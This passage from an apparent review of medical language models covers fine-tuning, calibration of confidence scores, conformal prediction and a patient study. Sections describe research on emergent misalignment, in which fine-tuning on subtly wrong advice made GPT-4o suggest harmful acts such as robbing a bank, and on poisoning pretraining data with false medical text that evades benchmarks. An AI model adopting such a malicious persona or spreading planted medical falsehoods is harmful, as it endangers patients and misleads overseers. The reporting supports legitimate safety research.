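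The researchers reviewed a sample of the multiple-choice questions that only the medical models had missed. The models were often heading towards the right diagnosis but overlooked a small detail in the image. In other cases, they matched a few obvious features to a textbook disease and ignored the rest of the case. Medical training seems to have given these models richer medical language but made them somewhat less careful at reading images. MedGemma 4B's score of 14.9% is a special case because it is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and some of its errors may come from the format.

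### Teaching a model new facts

Developers may also fine-tune a model to add facts it lacks, such as a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol. The evidence on whether this works is discouraging, though it comes from studies of general knowledge rather than medicine.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied PaLM 2-S, a general Google model from 2023, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* "Hallucination" usually means a fluent answer that the model has made up. They first asked the model each question 170 times in varied ways, and classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different mixes of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

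The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training early, before it had learned many of them, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training the harm grew in proportion to the number learned. A straight-line formula described the test accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. A model that learns a set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that learns a half-known, half-unknown set should score about 36%. When a model was trained on only unknown facts and training stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the facts it had previously always got right. After training to the end, it answered 55.8% of them correctly.

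Later work with other models had similar results. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what it had learned about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts into the training only partly prevented this.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts were new to the model. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was small. When all the training examples of one type, such as people's university subjects, were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it already knew about. Accuracy also fell on unrelated questions about the real world. When the training set kept some examples of the same type about familiar people, the decline was gradual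 at first.

Dang and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it predicts the next one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and much of the accuracy.

None of these experiments used medical facts, but the worst case in Dang's study resembles a plausible medical project. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on dosing rules for newly approved drugs, every example of that type would be new to the model, and it might start making mistakes on doses it previously got right. The common alternative is to look up the relevant text and put it in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights.

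### When the training answers are wrong

Fine-tuning on wrong labels makes a model less accurate on the task itself, as the experiment with corrected MedCalc-Bench labels showed. It can also harm the model's behavior far outside that task.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI, 2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time, then gave it 44 prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

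The models trained on wrong advice showed this behaviour in every field, while those trained on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that spreads in this way from a narrow fault to other areas.

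Ten of the 44 prompts were about health, so some of the effect in the model with bad health training may have come from questions on its training subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested only prompts from outside the training subject. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of them, compared with 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. Bad medical advice therefore did not cause unusually high misalignment.

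The effect also occurs in smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters that still wrote coherently 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to what the model learned before fine-tuning. Its original training text includes many kinds of characters, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Wrong advice is more likely to come from such a character, so fine-tuning on it can reduce the model's error on the training examples by making the model behave more like that character in general. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

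It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. In the health experiment, mild misbehaviour appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong. Physicians estimate that about 3% of MedQA's answer keys are wrong, and a miscalculated score is a different sort of error from dangerous advice. But the internal pattern was already stronger when only 5% of the answers were wrong, before the tests showed any misbehaviour, and the researchers point to earlier work in which much smaller shares changed a model's behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that some examples do more harm than others. Training on one 5% of the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a different 5%.

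The damage is fairly easy to reverse if someone notices it. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and similarly short training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so a model could pass a general safety test and still have its original fault.

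Ordinary medical benchmarks may not reveal such faults. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a tiny share of a large general training collection with false medical text. This was the text a model first learns from, not a fine-tuning set. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, but they scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered text. Checking the models' output against a database of known medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

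### Another hospital, another language

A training set can be correct and still cover only one hospital, specialty or country. The fine-tuned urgency ranker described earlier improved a great deal on Reddit posts but much less on a hospital's messages, even though it was trained separately for each. Training a model in one setting and using it in another is a harder test.

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained models to judge whether a passage in a clinical note stigmatises the patient, favours the patient or does neither. The passages came from maternity notes in New York and discharge notes from other specialties in Boston. The best model was GatorTron, a fairly small model already trained on clinical text. The table compares it with two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B (general) and Med42-70B (medically specialised),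 which were given worked examples from New York in their prompts. The scores are F1, averaged over the three categories.

| Model | New York maternity notes | Boston notes, other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned on New York notes | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Med42-70B, prompted | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned on Boston notes | 0.71 | 0.80 |

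Fine-tuning gave a clear lead in New York, but the lead shrank to a few points in Boston, where the margins of error overlapped. One reason is that the same word can have different connotations in different departments. "Difficult" was neutral in a maternity note about a difficult extraction, but stigmatising in a Boston note that called a patient "a difficult historian".

The team's choice of passages probably contributed as well. They searched for 55 loaded words, 13 of which never appeared in the New York notes. The Boston set has five passages for every word, so at least 65 of its 275 passages centre on a word that did not appear in the New York model's training data. Landi and colleagues conclude that the change of specialty matters more than the change of hospital, but both changed at once, so their design can't separate the two effects.

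Gains from fine-tuning can carry over to a new hospital when the correct answer doesn't depend on local habits. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned eight models to assign diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. All eight also improved substantially on descriptions from another institution, though this second set was small and covered a narrow range of diagnoses. The result makes sense because the codes come from a national catalogue, so a tumour should get the same code in every hospital.

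Switching languages is a bigger change. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from −1 for harmful to 2 for correct.

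Five small models that can run offline, two of them medically specialised, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading general model from Google's Gemini family scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, so the questions were answerable in Hausa. The second rater, who had not seen the first rater's scores, gave the small models a slightly higher Hausa average of 0.18 but found the same gap. The raters agreed much less on which answers were harmful, and the study covers only 128 responses.

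The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and BioMistral, did respectably in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size, and often did worse. Oladimeji and colleagues suspect that medical training in English didn't help in Hausa and may have weakened the models' other languages, but they couldn't test this without the developers' medical training data. MedGemma timed out on most of the Hausa questions, a failure that a user would notice, while the general models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B more often gave harmful answers.

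## Does a model's confidence show when it is wrong?

To a patient, a model's wrong answer usually looks much like a right one. If a model gave its wrong answers lower confidence scores, software could pass low-scoring answers to a nurse or doctor. Whether today's models provide such a score depends on what it is used for and how it is obtained.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

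The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second is perfectly calibrated, so the error is

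0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If a clinic accepted the model's 60 confident answers and had staff check the rest, 15 wrong answers would get through, almost half of the model's 31 mistakes.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the right answer has the higher score about 34% of the time and the two tie about 50% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.58.

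Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and they can separate them without being well calibrated. If the same model gave 69% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because 69 of the 100 answers are right, but the scores would be useless for finding the mistakes. If it gave 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, a cut-off between the two would catch every mistake, but the calibration error would be about 0.31. Both measures also depend on the answer key, since a confident right answer is counted as a confident error if the key is wrong.

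### Three sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. One can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods of these three kinds on two general models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. They used 583 cases from MedQA and two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, and revealed each case in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange to the full record.

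Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a long medical term can hide a model's doubt. One model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a type of drug poisoning. The software splits this term into five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"). The model was very unsure about "Ant", but the other four were easy to predict after that, so the average probability was 0.754, which looks fairly confident.

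The published example doesn't give the five separate token probabilities, but if the last four were 0.9 each, the first would be only 0.17, since (0.17 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.754. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.11, which better reflects the doubt about the first token. However, the product shrinks with every extra token, so diseases with long names get lower scores.

Agreement between repeated answers is a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same guess every time. A patient who mentions only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, so the answers should vary. Ren and colleagues found that the model mostly answered flu, which they attribute to how common flu is in its training data. The high agreement reflected the model's tendency to answer flu rather than the evidence about this patient.

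A model generates its stated percentages as text, like the rest of its answer, so they may not match its internal probabilities. In one of the studies described below, Llama 3 8B gave an average confidence of 97% on questions where the probability of its chosen letter averaged 28%. Stated percentages still separated right answers from wrong ones better than word probabilities or agreement between answers did on both sets of dialogues. They did poorly on the MedQA cases, where agreement between answers did best. With the same model, one method based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA and 0.50 on one of the dialogue sets. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method tested on exam questions will work on conversations.

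A correct diagnosis may also deserve low confidence. If a patient reports stomach pain and fever, a model might correctly answer food poisoning, but appendicitis and a urinary tract infection fit the same symptoms. Ren and colleagues therefore built a method that retrieves medical text about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and checks which of them the patient has confirmed, denied or not mentioned. With Llama 3.1 on one of the dialogue sets, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 methods, though this shows little about how it compares with the best of them.

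### How small the difference is

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. Each model had to divide 100% among the four answer options to show its confidence. Of the five models shown here, Llama OpenBio is specialised for medicine and the other four are general.

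| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The paper reports that confidence differed by 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers, although its own table gives 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. Four of the 12 models were slightly more confident when wrong, but only Qwen2-7B's difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker models tended to state higher confidence than the stronger ones. GPT-4o was underconfident on average, and its main problem was that its confidence barely changed when it was wrong.

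Word probabilities do better on exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general models on 2,522 MedQA questions in mid-2024. Each model chose a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave that letter. Every model typically stated a confidence of 90 or more. For each model, the researchers then identified the letter probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns show how many answers had a letter probability above that cut-off.

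| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right answers above cut-off | Wrong answers above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 79% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 66% | 9.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 66% | 37% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 44% | 12% |

GPT-4o got 89% of the 2,522 questions right. With the cut-off on its letter probabilities, a clinic could accept about 1,810 of the answers, of which about 36 would be wrong. Staff would have to check the other 710, about two-thirds of which would be right. This is a useful filter, but the researchers picked each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, so it would probably do a little worse on new questions.

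It also worked partly because the answer was a single letter, and so a single token, which avoids the problem with "anticholinergic toxicity". Patients' questions don't come with lettered options. Developers also don't always release the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and OpenAI doesn't provide probabilities for its reasoning models.

### Specialty and type of question

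Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had ten open models answer 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Six of the models were general, two were reasoning models and two were medically specialised. The best measure of confidence overall was agreement between answers. The researchers asked each question ten times, shuffled the options each time, and calculated the entropy of the chosen answers:

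entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the ten answers that went to each option. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If they split five to five, it is 0.69.

Models that did well on one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination did not always do well on the others. In obstetrics and gynaecology, Llama 3.2 3B answered only about 51% of the questions correctly, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 0.93, the best of any model shown for that specialty. Its answers varied when it was wrong, but its calibration was among the worst. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but much less well calibrated. Most models were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the types of question that were harder for them.

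Medical training didn't reliably make a model's confidence a better guide to its errors. The medically specialised Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, at 71.5%, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on those questions. Its confidence was therefore the least useful for spotting wrong answers there.

Asking every question ten times is slow and expensive, so Testoni and Calixto tried a cheaper signal for the two reasoning models, based on the length of the written reasoning, the number of questions the model asked itself, and how often it wrote "Wait". A simple statistical model trained on these counts did almost as well as the repeated answers, but they had to train it on questions with known answers.

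### Confident errors in radiology

Some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others, a difference that is lost in averages. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested 34 general and medically specialised models on 200 radiology questions. A radiologist marked which answer options could lead to serious harm or delay. The study measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. It counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, had been marked as risky, and had a confidence of at least 0.80.

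| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages retrieved from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

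With the clinicians' evidence, the average model went from 16 dangerously overconfident answers in 200 to about three, and all 34 models improved. This is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote it. The two realistic methods helped much less. The multi-step search raised accuracy but left dangerous overconfidence unchanged overall, and 18 of the 34 models got worse.

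The evidence made high-risk errors rarer, but it didn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. About two-thirds of these errors were confident without the evidence, and about 60% were still confident with it. Without evidence, average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

More computing didn't solve the problem either. For eight of the models, taking a majority vote over as many as 20 answers per question changed the average results by less than one point. The researchers also had three different models vote, but a vote can't fix a mistake that most of the voters share. In the question-only test, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average. The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions, and on the worst 15, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option.

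This doesn't necessarily contradict Testoni and Calixto's finding that agreement is the best signal, because the studies measured different things. Two groups of scores whose averages differ by only seven points can still be fairly well separated, and "best" in the earlier study meant only better than the alternatives. Shuffling the options may also have exposed some guesses that repeating an identical prompt would miss.

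### When information is missing

A model's low confidence is most useful as a warning when a patient leaves something out. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested five general models on 500 MedMCQA questions in two ways. The first test added notes, such as a warning that some clinical details might be missing, without changing the case. The second replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table leaves out Llama 3 8B, whose published figures for the second test don't add up.

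| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Calibration error | Chose "insufficient" after removal | Wrong and over 80% confident after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 23.8% | 76.0% |

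On the original questions, GPT-5 was close to perfectly calibrated, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. The warning notes changed little for any model. When the correct option was removed, GPT-5 declined to answer less often than GPT-4o, but its average confidence dropped to 69%. It was confident in 93 of its 404 wrong answers, compared with 214 of 309 for GPT-4o.

The test doesn't quite show how models respond when clinical information is missing, because all the patient's details were still there. A model that had worked out the right diagnosis would find it absent from the list, and "insufficient information" would be an odd way to describe that. The notes were also misleading, because no patient details were missing, so ignoring them was reasonable. Newer flagship models did much better in the similar test described earlier, where the researchers explicitly invited them to decline.

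In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete the facts needed to answer each question in MedQA and a private question bank. The models' uncertainty, measured from the probabilities of the options, rose only slightly. Adding an option to abstain raised it much more, even when the question was complete. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The abstain option therefore seems to make models more cautious in general, rather than better at detecting that a key fact is missing.

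The best contrary evidence comes from *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026). Its title is a reply to a 2025 paper in which Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the ability to judge their own medical reasoning. Nazzal wrote 45 synthetic vignettes of people whose memory problems were caused by either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis. Some vignettes contained conflicting signs, and others left out information such as a relative's account or a cognitive test. Nazzal gave each vignette to GPT-4.1-nano, a small general model, in three prompt formats and asked it for a diagnosis and its confidence.

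The model's confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence. Confidence also rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five points when information was missing. The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, and its AUROC was 0.876. Its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall.

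When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but included signs of depression, accuracy fell to 44.4% while confidence stayed at 72.8%. Missing evidence lowered confidence significantly, but conflicting evidence did not.

The AUROC is also based on only seven errors, since the model was 93.5% accurate in 108 trials. According to the published table, all seven were in two groups of moderate Alzheimer's cases, which contained only six different vignettes. A model's scores on six vignettes can't show how well its confidence would reveal errors across medicine. On the same test, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and GPT-5-nano only 0.644. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC couldn't be calculated.

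Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale: as they revealed more of each case, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly in step with its accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. Each correlation compares averages at only six levels of information, so a model with the same result could still give similar confidence scores to right and wrong answers at any given level.

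### Confidence in fine-tuned classifiers

Classifiers have an advantage over chatbots because many of them score each category, and staff can set a cut-off for those scores. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned classifiers with prompted general models on reports of medical device problems published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each report carries about nine of 1,154 possible labels, describing what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The researchers trained on reports from 2015 to 2023 and tested on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025.

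The researchers fine-tuned some models to calculate a probability for every label and others to write out the labels as text. The prompted models received ten similar examples with each report, and some also reasoned at length before answering. To test the confidence scores, the researchers removed the least confident predictions first and measured how quickly performance on the rest improved. They compared this improvement with that of a perfect ranking, so a result of 1 means the scores rank the predictions perfectly and 0 means they do no better than random removal.

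| Approach | Macro-F1 | Usefulness of confidence for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, probability for every label | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned, labels written as text | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Prompted, without long reasoning | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Prompted, with long reasoning | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The two best models overall, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a prompted GPT-5, tied with a macro-F1 of 0.54. GPT-5 did far better on the rarest labels (0.34 against 0.12), but the researchers couldn't test its confidence because its developer doesn't release word probabilities. A hospital that wants to send staff the reports its model is unsure about may therefore prefer the much smaller fine-tuned Llama.

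Prompted models that didn't reason at length scored from 0.20 to 0.60. The poor result for reasoning models is unexplained. They may settle on an answer during the reasoning, and then give the words of the final answer a probability near 1 whether or not it is correct.

The models' stated confidence percentages were almost useless on the sorting measure. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.00 with its stated confidence and 0.60 with the entropy of its word probabilities. A large Qwen3 model scored 0.01 and 0.54, respectively.

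Agarwal and colleagues also report that every group of models was underconfident. Their calibration measure looks only at labels that really applied to a report, though, so it can detect underconfidence but not overconfidence. This is encouraging evidence for fine-tuned classifiers, but it doesn't settle how they would do in a clinic's inbox, because device reports differ from patients' messages and nobody has measured how often the FDA's own labellers agree with one another.

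### Recalibrating on local data

A hospital can correct a model's confidence by collecting local cases with known answers and checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence. In the example at the start, staff would learn that the model is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and they would replace 90% with 75%. The calibration error would drop from 0.09 to zero.

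The 15 confident mistakes would remain, though. Recalibration changes the confidence scores but not the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Recalibrated scores would help a doctor decide how much weight to give an answer, but they wouldn't help the software choose which answers to send for review.

Calibration also varies by specialty, so applying one correction across the whole hospital could make calibration worse in some departments. Omar and colleagues recommend separate calibration curves for each model and specialty. This requires many labelled cases, because even with 50 cases at a given confidence level, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

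### Declining to answer

Software can also withhold any answer whose confidence is below a cut-off. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested this on drug recommendations for epilepsy, using data from local clinics. Raising the cut-off made the remaining recommendations more accurate but reduced their number, and specialists would have to handle the other cases. How well this works depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

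Models can also decide when to decline, but they do so inconsistently. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) tested three recent general models on 50 synthetic cases, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician, and they were not told how much evidence was missing. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations.

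Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more evidence in half of the cases after it had seen all of it. When Qwen chose its own question, it then gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% after receiving a randomly chosen fact, but its diagnoses weren't reliably more accurate. Letting Qwen ask for evidence, rather than only answer or abstain, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

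Models that grade answers should also decline when they can't grade reliably. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians more often declined to grade as the questions got harder, while the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never declined.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. If α is the acceptable error rate, the guarantee is

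P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 0.1, the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Machcha and colleagues describe a simple version for multiple-choice questions. The developers first take a calibration set, which is a group of questions with known answers, and give each question the score

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option.

They then find the score that 90% of calibration questions don't exceed. For a new question, the set includes every option whose score is no higher than this limit.

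With 100 calibration questions, the limit is the 91st smallest score rather than the 90th, to allow for the limited sample. If that score is 0.85, every option with a probability of at least 0.15 goes into the set. On a new question where the model gives the four options 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, the set contains the first two. A set with one option suggests that the model is fairly sure, and a large set suggests that someone should look at the case.

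The guarantee that the sets contain the right answer at a target rate holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. The rate is an average over all questions, so the sets can contain the right answer 95% of the time in cardiology and 80% in neurology and still meet a 90% target.

Testoni and Calixto built the sets from a model's repeated answers, again aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets included it 93.8% of the time and had 1.18 options on average. The medically specialised OpenBioLLM-70B just met the target at 90.1%, but its sets were larger (1.40 options) and included the right answer only 86.2% of the time in infectious diseases. Llama 3.1 70B reached 85.5% overall and missed the target in every specialty.

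The guarantee also requires that the new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a failure when they did not, although it tested risk models for chronic kidney disease rather than language models. The target was for the sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 97% of the time on data like those used for calibration, but only 22% to 25% of the time on patients from a different hospital database. One model gave a single answer for every patient in the second group, which looked decisive, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

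Patients' messages could easily cause the same problem. A team that calibrated on scripted cases would be using messages quite unlike the ones patients send. In the Medicaid study, GPT-5.5 caught far fewer hazards in real messages than in scripted ones. A sudden fall in the share of sets that contain the right answer is a clear sign that the patients have changed, but a hospital can detect that fall only after recording the true answers for some of its own patients.

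*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for such changes by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. When the subject changed, its answer sets contained the right answer more often than the standard method's. The questions came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, so it is unclear whether the correction would be enough when the patients change.

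## What happens when patients and the public use these models?

Patients decide for themselves what to tell a model, whereas researchers chose what it would read in the tests described so far. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). The best evidence on how well this works comes from a randomised experiment in the UK, which used models from 2024. A newer study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, without human users, and researchers still disagree about what its headline figure means.

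### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Between August and October 2024, each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and decided what to do as though it were happening to them at home. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

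Participants had to choose which of five healthcare services they needed, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged these lists. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the merged list.

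The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one general model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions directly, and collected 600 responses per model.

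| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of people using a model, which puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. Overall, participants chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to choose a less urgent service than the doctors had.

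The chatbots therefore made people worse at naming the illness, and neither better nor worse at deciding where to go for help. This comparison is solid because participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not. The comparison with the models on their own is less fair. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so a model that listed more conditions than the participants' average of 1.33 had more chances to be right.

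### Where the information got lost

During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 66% of the time, Llama 3 67% and Command R+ 73%. All three did much better when they had the full scenario. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 35%. So at most half of the conversations with a correct suggestion led to a correct answer, and probably fewer, because some participants must have thought of the condition themselves.

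One reason is that the models mixed right and wrong suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named, 39% were on the list, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the possible answers. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it.

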